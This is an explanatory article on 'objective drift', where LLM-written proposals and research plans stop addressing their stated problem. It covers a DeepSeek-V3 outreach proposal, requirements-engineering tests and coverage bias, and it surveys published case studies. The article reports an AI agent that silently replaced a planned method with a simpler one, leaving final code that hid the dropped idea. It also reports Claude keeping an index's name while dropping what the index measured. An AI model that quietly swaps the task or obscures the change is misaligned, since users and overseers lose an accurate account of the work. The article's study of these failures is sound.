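# When language-model proposals stop addressing the problem they state

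## What it means for a proposal to miss its own problem

People now use large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft project proposals, which describe a problem and argue for a way to solve it. Such a draft can describe the problem accurately and then offer a solution that does not fit. Objective drift is a name for this failure, in which the proposed solution no longer addresses the problem the proposal states, or the one someone gave the model.

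One published case is a proposal that the language model DeepSeek-V3 wrote for the New York City Mayor's Public Engagement Unit, which contacts residents directly to sign them up for benefits and help them with housing trouble. The proposal appears in *Towards Automated Scoping of AI for Social Good Projects* (Emmerson, Ghani and Shi, 2025), a study in which several language models wrote proposals for public agencies and charities.

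The proposal begins with a problem statement, which sets out what is wrong, for whom and why. The unit has trouble reaching all of the city's residents, especially those in underserved communities, who often have "limited access to digital platforms" and face socioeconomic barriers to joining public programs. As a result, they underuse the services, and the city understands their needs poorly.

The proposed solution is a software platform that works out how and when to contact each demographic group. It would analyze comments from social media, public forums and direct feedback channels, then train machine learning models on the results and on demographic and socioeconomic data. Computer vision software would look for patterns of participation in images of community events and public spaces. The proposal also lists the unit's internal records as a data source.

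The proposal fails in its use of social media data. Residents with little access to digital platforms post little on them, so a model trained on posts learns mostly about people who are already online. The unit would use that model to decide how to approach everyone else. Emmerson and colleagues call it illogical to collect data on platforms that the target population has limited means of using.

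The other sources vary in whether they conflict with the problem statement. Public forums do only if they are websites, and the proposal doesn't specify whether they are websites or town halls. Direct feedback could likewise mean a web form or a doorstep conversation. Images of an event don't depend on anyone's internet connection, but they show who came, and the unit's difficulty is with people who don't come. Emmerson and colleagues separately object that the public may have ethical concerns about a government office using cameras to surveil public spaces.

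Internal records are the best item on the list. The NYC Public Engagement Unit (2024) reports that its staff knocked on 122,000 doors and made 400,000 calls in 2024. That work reaches people whom no analysis of posts would find. In a release from the NYC Public Engagement Unit (2025), a Brooklyn resident whom staff helped enroll in food benefits at a neighborhood event praised the in-person help, "especially for people my age who are not computer savvy."

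Most of the objection would not apply to a version of the project that relied on those records. Limited access is also still some access, and a flyer from the NYC Public Engagement Unit lists social media feeds among the places where staff meet residents. So the mismatch is a matter of degree. Emmerson and colleagues describe it as a detail that a human expert would probably have considered, not as a catastrophic flaw.

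Human experts worked with the same office on a project described in *Proactive Outreach to Reduce Harassment of NYC Rental Housing Tenants*, from Data Science for Social Good, a program that pairs students with public agencies. The team predicted which tenants were at risk of harassment by landlords who wanted them out. It used the office's past outreach attempts and their outcomes, landlords' previous violations, calls to the city's 311 line and the Census. Tenants did not need a social media account to appear in any of these sources. According to *Using Machine Learning to Help Vulnerable Tenants in New York City*, the best model could help the office find 59% more buildings where tenants face harassment, with the same resources. The comparison with DeepSeek-V3 is hardly fair, because the team collaborated with the office, had its data and took on a narrower problem, but the project does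 show that suitable data existed.

### How a language model writes a proposal

A language model takes some text and computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the document is complete. *Human-in-the-Loop Control of Objective Drift in LLM-Assisted Computer Science Education* (Dranias and Whitley, 2026) describes the same loop in AI programming assistants, where each output depends on the exchange so far.

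When DeepSeek-V3 produced the words "social media," its input already included its own sentence about limited digital access. But the basic loop has no step that checks the finished solution against the problem statement. Developers can add one, for example by having the model review its draft or by rewarding it during training for plans that meet the stated requirements.

Emmerson and colleagues did ask for solutions that fit their problems. The generation prompt in their appendix instructs the model to write a title, a problem statement and a proposed solution, with a motivation for each technique and a list of data sources. The solution must suit any data constraints that the problem introduces, but the model must also avoid outreach initiatives. For an office whose whole job is outreach and whose hardest cases are offline, this rules out the obvious solution of sending more people to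 knock on doors. If DeepSeek-V3 worked from this wording, the prompt is partly responsible for the mismatch.

Most proposals include a problem, a motivation, a method, data and a measure of success, though the names vary. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that generate research ideas, requires ten fields, including a question, a method, experiments, success criteria and a resource plan. The New York proposal has no measure of success, so readers can't tell what result would count as failure.

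The order in which people settle these parts also matters. *Scoping Data (for Social Good) Projects*, a guide for human teams from Data Science for Social Good, starts with goals, moves to the actions an organization can take, and only then turns to data and analysis. It deliberately puts data third so that projects stay "problem-centric and not data-centric." It also has teams check each data source for collection bias. A team checking social media would have to consider its data precondition, meaning what must be true of the world for the data to exist and to cover the target population. Here, residents must have accounts and use them, and the problem statement gives good reason to think that many do not.

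### Rubrics and LLM judges

Expert reading is slow and expensive, so researchers often grade with an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares texts. It usually follows a rubric, a list of written criteria.

One research goal in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) is to design a framework that keeps the documentation of software tools accurate and useful for the language models that operate them. The rubric for this goal has ten items, including that the framework must be fully automated and must handle a large number of tools. For each item, the judge checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as consistency with the overall plan, and lists any that it breaks. An item counts as satisfied only if this list is empty, and the plan's score is the share of items satisfied.

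Emmerson and colleagues rate thoroughness from 1 to 5. A 2 means that the approach makes technical sense but has no connection to the problem statement, and a 3 means that it is sound but addresses issues outside the problem statement. The New York proposal fits neither description, because its approach is connected to the right problem but relies on data that the problem makes unsuitable. A grader who followed the wording could reasonably give it a 4, the score for an approach that is broadly motivated by the target problem but has too little detail.

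Zhou and colleagues score proposals more finely, including one score for whether the method addresses the stated bottleneck and another for whether the data are feasible in terms of access, licenses and labels. Social media posts could score well on data feasibility because they are plentiful, even though they are mostly about people other than those the problem concerns.

### Three forms of objective drift

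The New York case is a contradiction because the solution depends on something that conflicts with a fact in the problem statement. A reader can catch this from the proposal alone.

A model can also substitute an easier or different problem for the real one. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) documents this in models given defective questions, including one that falsely assumes quenching and tempering, two different heat treatments for metal, are the same thing. The model ignores the false premise, answers the well-defined part about enthalpy and phase transformations, and treats that part as the whole task. In *ForeSci* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can judge where research should go next, agents looking for a field's main bottleneck may similarly mistake a symptom or a proposed solution for the root cause. A project based on that diagnosis can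 be carried out flawlessly without addressing the cause.

People also make proposals that miss their own problem. Data Science for Social Good recounts a project with Chicago's public health department that initially aimed to make inspections for lead hazards more effective. The department's real goal was to prevent lead poisoning, and fixing a home does that only if a child is likely to live there. Targeting homes that contain lead could therefore meet the initial goal without preventing poisoning. The team revised the goal twice and ended up identifying the children at high risk and targeting interventions at their homes.

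Drift can be hard to distinguish from good planning, because good planners also narrow problems. Zhou and colleagues reward a proposal for turning a broad topic into a bounded question that someone can answer. Narrowing becomes drift when the proposal still promises to solve the original problem, or when it drops the part that mattered. To judge that, a reader often has to know what the client wanted, which the proposal may not state.

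Finally, a proposal can address its stated problem at first and drift from it later, during revision or execution. Kruthof (2026) studied revision in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Models received a research brief with hard constraints, which every acceptable proposal must meet, and then a series of requests such as "Make it more novel." An LLM judge scored the final version from 0 to 4 on several measures, including objective fidelity (whether the proposal still answers the question it was given) and constraint adherence (whether it respects all the hard constraints).

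A study that doubles its budget without saying so breaks the brief but may still answer its question. Whether this counts as objective drift depends on the constraint. Exceeding a page limit doesn't defeat a proposal's purpose, but requiring internet access does if the brief is for a service whose users have none. Evidence that proposals break constraints is therefore closely related to evidence of objective drift, but not the same. Kruthof also points out that such departures can go unnoticed in proposals but would be caught in software, because bad code fails a test, while a plan that exceeds its budget still reads as a complete plan.

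*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents, models that act through tools over many steps, take a machine learning idea all the way to a paper. One plan was to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a particular tree search planner and train the two together. The run hit computing limits with 1% of the training steps complete. The agent then rewrote the script around a simpler standard method, on the grounds that this would be far more efficient. It no doubt was, but the change removed the combination, which was the whole idea. A reader who saw only the final code couldn't tell that the idea had been dropped, so catching this kind of departure during execution requires the earlier plan as well as the result.

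### Neighboring failures and unsettled names

Invented facts are a separate fault. The New York proposal cites unnamed "recent surveys" for its claim that over 30% of residents in underserved areas don't know about available services, but even a perfect citation would not make the social media data suitable. A plan that is merely expensive still addresses its problem, and someone with more money could carry it out. Goal drift concerns what an agent does over a long period, whereas DeepSeek-V3 went wrong within two paragraphs. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, for example, Arike, Donoway and colleagues told agents in a simulated stock market to minimize carbon emissions, then spent 30 simulated quarters pressing them to pursue profit.

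Researchers have not agreed on a name for this failure. Emmerson and colleagues wrote only that models "struggle to maintain clear objectives." Kruthof writes of "constraint drift," and Trehan and Chopra of "implementation drift." Dranias and Whitley use "objective drift" for programming sessions in which each output looks plausible but small errors accumulate until the code no longer matches its specification. That gradual process fits long revisions better than it fits the New York example, where the contradictory statements are a few sentences apart.

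The definitions differ along with the names, so a rate measured under one definition does not apply to another. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) defines drift in AI-written code broadly, to include solving the wrong problem, ignoring stated constraints, and also making unrequested changes, even when the code does its original job correctly.

In *When the Means Become the End*, a draft written with the AI model Claude, Lalitha (2026) proposes the term "instrumental-terminal goal inversion" for a document that has every required section but does not do what its reader needed. Lalitha also predicts that the more format requirements a prompt has, the more often the purpose gets lost. If so, the standard proposal template would be part of the problem. Lalitha outlines an experiment that could settle this but reports no results.

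## Theory: testing whether a solution answers its problem

Software engineers have a test for whether a planned system would solve its problem, and with some care it works on project proposals too. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), where it takes the form of a short formula:

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, what the customer wants to be true of the world once the system is running. S is the specification, a description of what the system itself will do. K is domain knowledge, the relevant facts about the world that hold whether or not anyone builds the system. The comma means "together with," and ⊢ means that what is on its right follows logically from what is on its left. The formula means that, given these facts, a system that behaves as specified will bring about what the customer wants.

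The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary based on the 1997 paper, sorts K, R and S by grammatical mood. Statements in K are indicative, meaning they describe how things are. Statements in R and S are optative, meaning they express wishes, and engineers can implement those in S directly.

*Requirements Engineering* (Bennaceur, Tun and colleagues, 2019) uses a library as an example. The rule that a reader may borrow up to ten books at a time is a requirement. The claim that readers always return their loans on time is an assumption about the world, so it belongs in K. A demand that programmers write the software in C# is neither, because it concerns the program and not the library. Zave's summary of her own paper is that only the environment matters for requirements. By that standard, "use AI" is not a requirement of a project to reach residents, only one possible way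 of reaching them.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through a complete example, the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. One requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software can't make anyone pay, and it can't detect a visitor entering. It can only register coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock the barrier. Showing that it meets the requirement therefore depends on three facts about the turnstile: nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, nobody can push it while it is locked, and a hydraulic damper keeps successive pushes at least 760 milliseconds apart. Given those facts, the requirement holds if the software keeps the barrier locked until someone pays, and relocks it within 760 milliseconds once visitors have used up their coins.

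Without the damper, the argument fails even though the software is unchanged, because a second visitor could push 100 milliseconds after the first and get in free before the lock closed. A proposal can fail in the same way when the system would run as described but the world lacks something the plan relied on.

### Applying the test to the New York proposal

For the Public Engagement Unit, R is roughly that residents, especially in underserved communities, know about city services and use them. S is the proposed platform, and K includes the problem statement's two facts about these residents, that they have limited digital access and that they face socioeconomic barriers.

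For R to follow from K and S, the data must show how members of each group respond to different kinds of contact, the model must learn this correctly, the office must follow the model's recommendations, and residents must sign up once contacted. The first of these steps depends on the data preconditions, which a reader can write down and check one source at a time.

| Data source | Data precondition | Comparison with the problem statement |
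|---|---|---|
| Social media | Residents have accounts and post about their needs or city services | Conflict: these residents often have limited access to the platforms |
| Public forums | Residents attend meetings or write on a website | Conflict if the forum is online, doubtful if it is a meeting |
| Direct feedback channels | Residents know the office and send it comments | Doubtful: the office has trouble reaching these residents |
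| Images of events and public spaces | Residents go where the cameras are | No conflict over digital access, but people who stay away leave no trace |
| Demographic and socioeconomic data | Someone has counted residents, online or not | No conflict, but the data don't show how anyone responds to contact |
| Internal records | Staff log their attempts to reach people, including failed ones | No conflict |
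| Other public datasets | Unknown, because the proposal names none | Impossible to check |

Social media is the only entry whose precondition clearly conflicts with K. Strictly speaking, K conflicts with an unwritten assumption the argument needs, that people who post can represent people who don't. K doesn't conflict with S itself, since software can download posts no matter how many residents are offline.

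In *From Worlds to Machines*, van Lamsweerde gives such assumptions their own place in the formula, beside the specification and the domain facts, and requires all these statements to be consistent with each other. Consistency matters because a contradiction entails everything in classical logic. If K contained both "these residents rarely post" and "these residents post as much as anyone," both R and the conclusion that the project fails would follow.

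The demographic data illustrate a different weakness. A census can cover the whole target population yet contain nothing about whether people answer the phone, so good coverage is necessary for this project but not sufficient.

The proposal has another gap. According to the problem statement, socioeconomic barriers reduce participation, but the platform only chooses the channel and timing of a message. A resident who can't take time off work to apply for a benefit could get a perfectly timed call and still not apply. Emmerson and colleagues don't raise this gap, which could matter as much as the social media data.

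Van Lamsweerde notes that engineers can negotiate or weaken statements about what they want, but not statements of fact. Someone repairing the proposal could therefore change only S or R.

One way to change S is to collect the data offline. Staff would ask residents at the door or by phone how they prefer to hear from the city, record which attempts got an answer, and train the model on those records. The new precondition is that staff can reach residents at home or by phone. This is plausible for an office whose staff already visit and call many residents, although some people will never answer.

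Changing R means narrowing the claim. The proposal could promise only to improve contact with residents who already use social media, and posts would be reasonable data for that. Jackson and Zave narrow a requirement in much the same way. The zoo wants everyone who has paid to be able to enter, but a police cordon could keep a paying visitor out, so they require only that the machine not prevent entry. A narrower New York project would also need a narrower title and problem statement, or the objective drift would remain.

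Deleting the sentence about limited digital access would also remove the contradiction, but people's access would still be limited. Such an edit can defeat any check that only compares one part of a document with another. Bennaceur and colleagues list five criteria from Zave and Jackson for deciding when requirements work is finished. Two of them guard against this problem by requiring engineers to confirm both the requirements and the domain facts with stakeholders.

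### Right answers to the wrong problem

The entailment test takes R as given, so a proposal can pass it while pursuing the wrong goal. Statisticians call this an error of the third kind. The first kind is rejecting a true hypothesis, and the second is failing to reject a false one. *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (Kimball, 1957) added the third, "the error committed by giving the right answer to the wrong problem."

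In one of Kimball's cases, an engineer brought a statistician a list of particle diameters. He said his method couldn't detect anything smaller than 0.7 and asked how to estimate the mean and variance. The statistician, who was busy, handed him a paper on truncated normal distributions, a standard tool for samples that are missing one end. But the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured what percentage of them were larger than each of several diameters. His data were the percentages, and the diameters were only the points at which he measured them, not a sample of particles. The mistake came to light because one of his calculations gave a value far outside the range of a table in the paper.

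Another case is closer to a failed data precondition. A geneticist wanted to compare the mutations caused by gamma rays and neutrons. The neutron beam contained about 7% gamma radiation, so he reduced the recorded neutron dose by 7%, but his counts still included the mutations the gamma rays had caused. A statistician fitted two lines to these numbers and correctly tested the difference between their slopes, without asking how the dose had been adjusted.

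Kimball attributes such errors mainly to poor communication, in which researchers leave out context and consultants don't ask for it. This fits the New York case only partly, since DeepSeek-V3 had no client to question, but its own problem statement already contained the crucial fact. The diagnosis fits the Chicago lead project better, where the initial goal of more effective inspections was not what the health department really wanted. A model given only that goal could write a proposal that passes the entailment test and still commits an error of the third kind.

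Jackson and Zave face the same difficulty in their example of a zoo turnstile. The requirement could concern controlling the turnstile, admitting visitors, or the zoo's profits. If it concerns profits, perhaps the developers should recommend selling the land. Logic cannot determine which requirement is the right one, so somebody has to ask the owner.

Convenience is another cause. *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* argues that many statisticians replace the researcher's question with one that is mathematically easier. In some of its examples, standard methods could have answered the original question. Language models make a similar substitution when they answer only the well-defined part of a defective question, though not necessarily for the same reason.

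Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, define this error as a probability: how likely it is that someone worked out an answer to the wrong problem instead of the one that needed solving. By that definition, a model could have an error rate, as a medical test does. Measuring this rate is hard because someone has to decide which problem was the right one for each proposal. Emmerson and colleagues found this a recurrent challenge in their own study, since people with different knowledge and backgrounds disagree about which problems are important.

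### How wrong the platform data could be

The entailment test gives a yes-or-no answer. When data miss part of the population, survey researchers can also calculate the size of the resulting error. *Coverage error*, a University of Michigan glossary entry, traces this error to a mismatch between the target population and the sampling frame, the list researchers draw their sample from. For social media data, the frame is in effect the set of people who post.

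Suppose that a share u of the population is missing from the frame. Let C be the average of some quantity among the people in the frame, and let M be its average among the missing. The true average for the whole population weights each part by its size:

true average = (1 − u) × C + u × M

Data from the platform can at best give C. The bias is the difference between C and the true average:

bias = C − [(1 − u) × C + u × M] = u × (C − M)

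So the bias equals the uncovered share multiplied by the difference between the covered and uncovered averages.

In an invented example, 40% of a group of residents are offline. Among those online, 80% know about a city service, and among those offline, 40% do. True awareness is therefore 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%. The estimate from platform data is 80%, so the bias is 16 points, which matches the formula: 0.4 × (80 − 40) = 16.

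For an outreach office, the consequences are worse than a 16-point error suggests. If the group has 1,000 members, 360 don't know about the service, of whom 120 are online and 240 are offline. The data therefore omits two thirds of the people the office most needs to find. For offline residents, the platform's figure is off by 40 points.

A larger sample does not reduce the bias. It reduces only the random error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. The table continues the invented case and assumes that the sample is drawn at random from everyone online. Typical error here means the root-mean-square error, which combines the bias with the random error.

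| People sampled from the platform | Estimate with 95% margin of error | Typical error relative to the true 64% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% ± 7.8 points | 16.5 points |
| 10,000 | 80% ± 0.8 points | 16.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 80% ± 0.08 points | 16.0 points |

The million-person sample is arguably the most dangerous, because its tiny margin of error makes it look accurate. A random sample of nine people from the whole group, online and offline, would also have a typical error of 16 points, provided that all nine answered. With a hundred people, the typical error would fall below 5 points. For this purpose, an afternoon spent surveying randomly chosen homes could be more useful than collecting every post in the city.

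By the formula, missing some residents would cause no bias if online and offline residents were equally aware of the service, because C − M would be zero. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Coverage Rates Definitions* similarly explains that coverage matters because a survey may give an inaccurate picture if the people it misses differ from the people it includes. The New York proposal can't easily assume equal awareness, because its problem statement links limited digital access to low participation, which implies that the two groups differ.

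Analysts often try to correct for missing people by giving extra weight to online residents who resemble offline ones in, say, age and income. This works if online and offline people of the same age and income would give similar answers. Schnell, Noack and Torregroza (2017), in *Differences in General Health of Internet Users and Non-users*, point out that no standard weighting method removes the bias when a person's chance of being missing depends on what researchers want to measure. They propose that health is such a case. Awareness of city services could easily be another, since many people learn about services online.

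Internet access has spread, so u is smaller than it once was in many places. Even so, *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025), which analyzed survey data from 2010 to 2019, warns that incomplete coverage may still threaten data quality. Social media posts also represent far fewer people than have internet access, because a resident can be online without an account, or have an account and never post. *Selection Bias in Web Surveys* (Bethlehem, 2010) treats such self-selection as a separate problem from undercoverage. The invented example leaves it out by assuming that everyone online is equally likely to appear in the data, so estimates from real posts could be further off than the formula implies.

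### Where the test gives no clear answer

The words "often" and "limited" in the problem statement could describe many different situations. If 5% of the invented group were offline instead of 40%, the bias would be 2 points, and few offices would care. The requirement can also be a matter of degree. Taken literally, a promise to reach all residents is one that almost any project would fail to keep. Since 60% of the invented group is online, a project that works only online could keep a promise to reach half of the group, but not 80%. Van Lamsweerde warns that arguments about requirements of the form "at least X%" are much more complicated, and that engineers have little support for handling them.

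The facts in K can also be wrong or unstated, and the result can then be dangerous even if the reasoning is flawless. Van Lamsweerde's main example is a car whose software releases the handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. On a hot day, the air conditioner can speed up the engine too. A false assumption may also have caused a serious incident at Warsaw airport, where an Airbus A320 landed in the rain. Its braking logic may have relied on the wheels turning whenever the plane was moving along the runway, which isn't true when a plane is aquaplaning.

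Van Lamsweerde recommends finding such assumptions by negating each doubtful statement and looking for circumstances that would make the negation true. For example, residents might not post about city services because they have no internet connection, have no account or have never heard of the services. Even residents with excellent internet access may not have heard of them. An analyst who studies posts to find out why people don't use a service will hear mostly from people who know that it exists.

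Emmerson and colleagues print a second proposal for the same office, which shows that a reader's ability to spot a mismatch depends on what the problem statement includes. A more elaborate system wrote this one, after retrieving material about the organization, its challenges and relevant research. The stated problem is that language barriers keep New Yorkers from housing services, and the solution is an AI assistant that works in more than 20 languages. The problem statement doesn't mention digital access, so a reader who has only this text will find no contradiction. But if residents need a website or an app to use the assistant, it would miss many of the same people, and only a reader who already knows about the access problem would notice.

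Proof is also harder when a solution depends on people. A locked turnstile stays shut, but van Lamsweerde classes people as "biddable," meaning that a designer can ask them to act but can't make them. For a social project, ⊢ therefore has to mean something like "makes likely" rather than "guarantees," and a small trial may be better evidence than any derivation. A measurable requirement helps. Bennaceur and colleagues observe that no one can prove a system's response time is "small enough," but someone can check whether it is "smaller than 2 s." "Effectively reaching" residents is vague in the same way as "small enough."

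Finally, a proposal can pass and still be a bad idea. The formula leaves out cost, privacy, and whether a cheaper plan would work as well, unless someone writes them into the requirement. A proposal to send staff to every home in the city every week would probably pass, even though it would be too expensive to fund.

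## Case reports: mismatches found in generated proposals

Published examples can show that language models write mismatched proposals and roughly what the mismatches look like, but not how common they are, because authors choose which examples to print and seldom count the rest. Most of the examples here come from models released in 2024 and early 2025. Newer models have since replaced them and may or may not make the same mistakes.

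### The social-good study

The New York proposal comes from a comparison in which Emmerson and colleagues had language models write 126 proposals. They wanted to know whether a model could do some of the work of scoping, which means finding a problem that an organization has and a method that might solve it. Few people can do this well, and they argue that even a substitute 60% as effective would help.

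The study's human baseline was a set of summaries of 21 projects from Data Science for Social Good, where an experienced researcher guides the scoping. The models started from the organizations involved and had to choose a problem themselves. So the study can only show whether a proposal's solution matches its own problem statement, not whether a model would solve a problem that a client brings to it.

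Three base models took part: DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each wrote one proposal per project unaided and another as the core of an agent that gathers information first. The agent works in four steps:

1. It finds web pages about the organizations and summarizes their aims.
2. It searches the web for problems they might face, rates each from 0 to 100 for relevance and tractability, and picks one at random, with better odds for higher ratings.
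3. It searches academic papers for suitable AI methods, summarizes up to ten papers, including their limitations, and keeps the five it rates highest.
4. It writes the proposal from what it has kept.

One project involved Conservation International, IBM, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The agent listed problems for this group ranging from probation reform to the illegal wildlife trade, which it rated 90 for relevance and 85 for tractability. It then found papers on monitoring animal behavior and identifying fish species, and proposed a system to detect trafficked animal parts. Someone would still have to check that a method for identifying fish also works on a detached shark fin. The agent has no step for checking this or for comparing the finished text with the problem.

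A reviewer who didn't know where each proposal came from rated it from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- **Appropriateness:** whether the problem is specific, relevant to the organization and in need of AI.
- **Thoroughness:** how concrete the solution is, and whether it connects to the problem.
- **Feasibility:** whether the organization could solve the problem with the resources it has.
- **Expected effectiveness:** how much would change if the solution worked.

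The table gives the average scores of the human proposals, then how far the models' averages were above or below them.

| Proposals | Appropriateness | Thoroughness | Feasibility | Expected effectiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.10 | 3.81 | 3.86 | 3.67 | 3.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.71 | −0.48 | −0.71 | −0.57 | −0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 with agent | −0.05 | +0.14 | −0.19 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
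| GPT-4o | −0.38 | −0.24 | −0.29 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-4o with agent | +0.05 | +0.24 | −0.05 | +0.29 | +0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.57 | +0.24 | +0.76 | +0.76 | +0.58 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with agent | +0.52 | +0.38 | +0.81 | +0.48 | +0.55 |

Chance would rarely produce a deficit as large as DeepSeek-V3's (p = 0.0017) or a lead as large as Gemini's (p = 0.0022). The agent raised DeepSeek-V3's average by 0.58 points (p = 0.019), which brought it level with the human proposals. It did not improve Gemini's average, and GPT-4o's gain of 0.37 could easily be chance (p = 0.49). Emmerson and colleagues infer that retrieval mostly helps models that lack the necessary knowledge.

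That is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With three such comparisons, a cautious reader would want each p-value below about 0.017, and DeepSeek-V3's is slightly above that. The researchers also don't say whether the unaided models received the agent's final prompt, so different instructions could account for some of the gain. And GPT-4o had rewritten the human proposals to match the format of the others, which kept the reviewer from recognizing them by their style but could also have made them better or worse.

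None of these scores measures objective drift. Thoroughness comes closest, and DeepSeek-V3 lost a net 10 points on it over 21 proposals (p = 0.057). That loss could come from ten proposals with slightly too little detail or from five that missed their problems badly. The scale for expected effectiveness penalizes the fault in the New York proposal only lightly, since an approach with "a large risk for bias" can still earn a 4.

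One person seems to have rated all 147 proposals, including the human ones. The paper mentions only "a blind reviewer" and refers readers to a Section 7 for notes on the experimental design, but it has just five numbered sections. Each human average on a single criterion gives a whole number when multiplied by 21 (for appropriateness, 4.0952 × 21 = 86), and so do the models' differences. If two people had rated each proposal, some of these totals would probably have ended in a half. The p-values account for variation among projects but not among reviewers, and a second reviewer might have ranked the models differently. Scores from LLM judges can't substitute for a second reviewer's, because they barely correlated with the first reviewer's.

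Emmerson and colleagues write that mismatches arise "occasionally" in the unaided models' proposals, but give no count. The unaided models wrote 63 proposals in the main comparison, so "occasionally" could mean three or fifteen. The researchers also don't report whether the agent's proposals contained fewer mismatches or whether the human proposals contained any. Someone could find out without a new experiment by comparing each solution with its problem statement and counting the mismatches.

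### A count of misaligned hypotheses

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on a related task, working out a scientific hypothesis. It collected 1,386 papers from 12 disciplines and used a language model to extract each paper's research question, background, main hypothesis and "inspirations," the earlier ideas that the paper combined. Other models were then given the question, background and correct inspirations and asked for a hypothesis, which was scored from 0 to 5 on how well it covered the key points of the published one. The models averaged between 43% and 57% of the maximum.

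To find out what went wrong, Liu and colleagues took a random sample of 100 failures and sorted them by cause:

| Cause of failure | Share of the 100 failures |
|---|---|
| Left out key elements of the background or inspirations | 52% |
| Combined the inspirations only superficially | 27% |
| Fluent, but misaligned with the research question | 13% |
| Minor issues | 8% |

The misaligned hypotheses are close to objective drift, because each model was given the question and wrote a fluent answer to something else. They make up 13% of the failures, not 13% of everything the models wrote. They would be 2.6% of a model's output if it failed on 20% of its attempts, and 7.8% if it failed on 60%. Liu and colleagues don't give the cutoff score for failure or the number of hypotheses that fell below it, so nobody can convert the 13% into a rate for all output. They also don't say which models the failures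 came from or who sorted them. Sampling error alone means the share of failures could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%.

The largest category may also contain some drift. A hypothesis might no longer answer the question if it omits a condition set out in the background, but it probably still does if it omits a useful technique. However, because hypotheses are compared with a published one, a sensible answer that differs from it would get a low score.

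The benchmark also tests whether models can pick useful inspirations from a list of papers. Only 4% of the sampled failures on that test came from misunderstanding the research question. If that holds for other tasks, misaligned answers usually occur when a model interprets the question well enough but departs from it while composing the answer, which also best describes the New York case.

### Research plans that depend on something missing

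In one of the four machine learning projects that Trehan and Chopra attempted, the data did not meet a precondition of the method. The project built on Dreamer, a system that learns a simulation of its environment and uses it to decide how to act. Dreamer collects its own data by acting as it learns. The AI-written plan instead had it learn from a fixed set of images recorded while an agent acted at random. Such images cover few of the situations that a skilled agent would reach. Anyone familiar with Dreamer could have spotted the mismatch in the plan, but the pipeline's evaluation detected it only after the experiment had run.

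The proposed solution may also have had much the same problem it was meant to solve. The problem statement said that systems that learn to reconstruct images pixel by pixel can lose small visual details that matter for the task. The proposal was to reconstruct another AI model's representation of each image instead of the image itself. Trehan and Chopra sent the idea to researchers whose papers it drew on, and one replied that this was among the first things they had tried. In their experience, such methods "can fail to capture fine-grained information for control." Another researcher found the idea worth exploring, so the reply casts serious doubt on the proposal but doesn't refute it.

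The project whose agent dropped its planned tree search also had an experiment that couldn't test its idea. The planner was supposed to avoid rare disasters in unpredictable environments. The agents chose FrozenLake for the test, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. Both the new system and the standard one had almost no disasters, so the results could not show which was safer.

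Trehan and Chopra also describe a model that misread its source. A paper had suggested, as future work, that cooperating agents could design their signals from public observations or from the task. The model turned this into a proposal for agents that must cooperate with strangers whose signals they don't know. The paper's authors said they had not meant this, but called it a challenging and important question. A substituted problem can be worth solving, but solving it leaves the original unsolved. Trehan and Chopra say their work can't establish how common any of these failures is, because it covered only four ideas, each run once.

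*Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a system in which several AI agents search the literature and revise an idea over three rounds. The paper examines four ideas that fell short of its quality threshold. One builds on the language model LLaMA-2-7B, but its central mechanism needs a summary of the input that LLaMA-2-7B doesn't produce and that normally comes only from a different type of model, called an encoder. Another is meant to predict the future when the user enters a future date, but the proposal gives no reason why patterns in past data should hold until then.

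One of the remaining two ideas lacks an explanation of how its parts connect, and the other combines so many techniques that no single contribution stands out. These are faults in the method. Chen and Zhang don't report that any of the four ideas fails to address its stated problem, so their analysis is evidence of related failures more than of objective drift.

A better example is an idea that Chen and Zhang present as a success. It began as a way to make several AI agents reason more accurately by weighting each agent's answer by its confidence. By the second round of revision, it had become a system for swarms of disaster-response drones. Chen and Zhang traced the technical terms in each version to their sources and found that only 6 of the 51 in the first revision came from the initial idea. The change let nobody down, because the system's purpose was to find novel ideas and it had no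 client. For a client who had asked for better reasoning, it would have been an extreme case of drift.

The undated blog post *Coherent, plausible, and wrong* describes how Anthropic's model Claude changed a plan to suit the available data. A user of research databases asked Claude for an index of how vacuous research papers are, as an April Fools' project. Claude's first version had six components, including the density of buzzwords in abstracts and the share of adjectives in titles. When the user remarked that the text of titles and abstracts might be hard to extract, Claude switched to other metadata and added a seventh component. Its stated reason for the change was that metadata are "harder to game."

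The new data were easier to get, but author and affiliation records can't show whether a paper's abstract is full of buzzwords. Claude had kept the index's name but dropped much of what it was supposed to measure. In a separate conversation, Claude did find fault with the question after the user told it to consider first whether it was the right one. It objected that "vacuity" lumps together several different problems, and suggested comparing a paper's rhetorical ambition with its measurable influence. This is one person's experience with a deliberately silly request, and according to the post, a prompt that works on one version of a model may not work on the next.

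### Public policy, development and health

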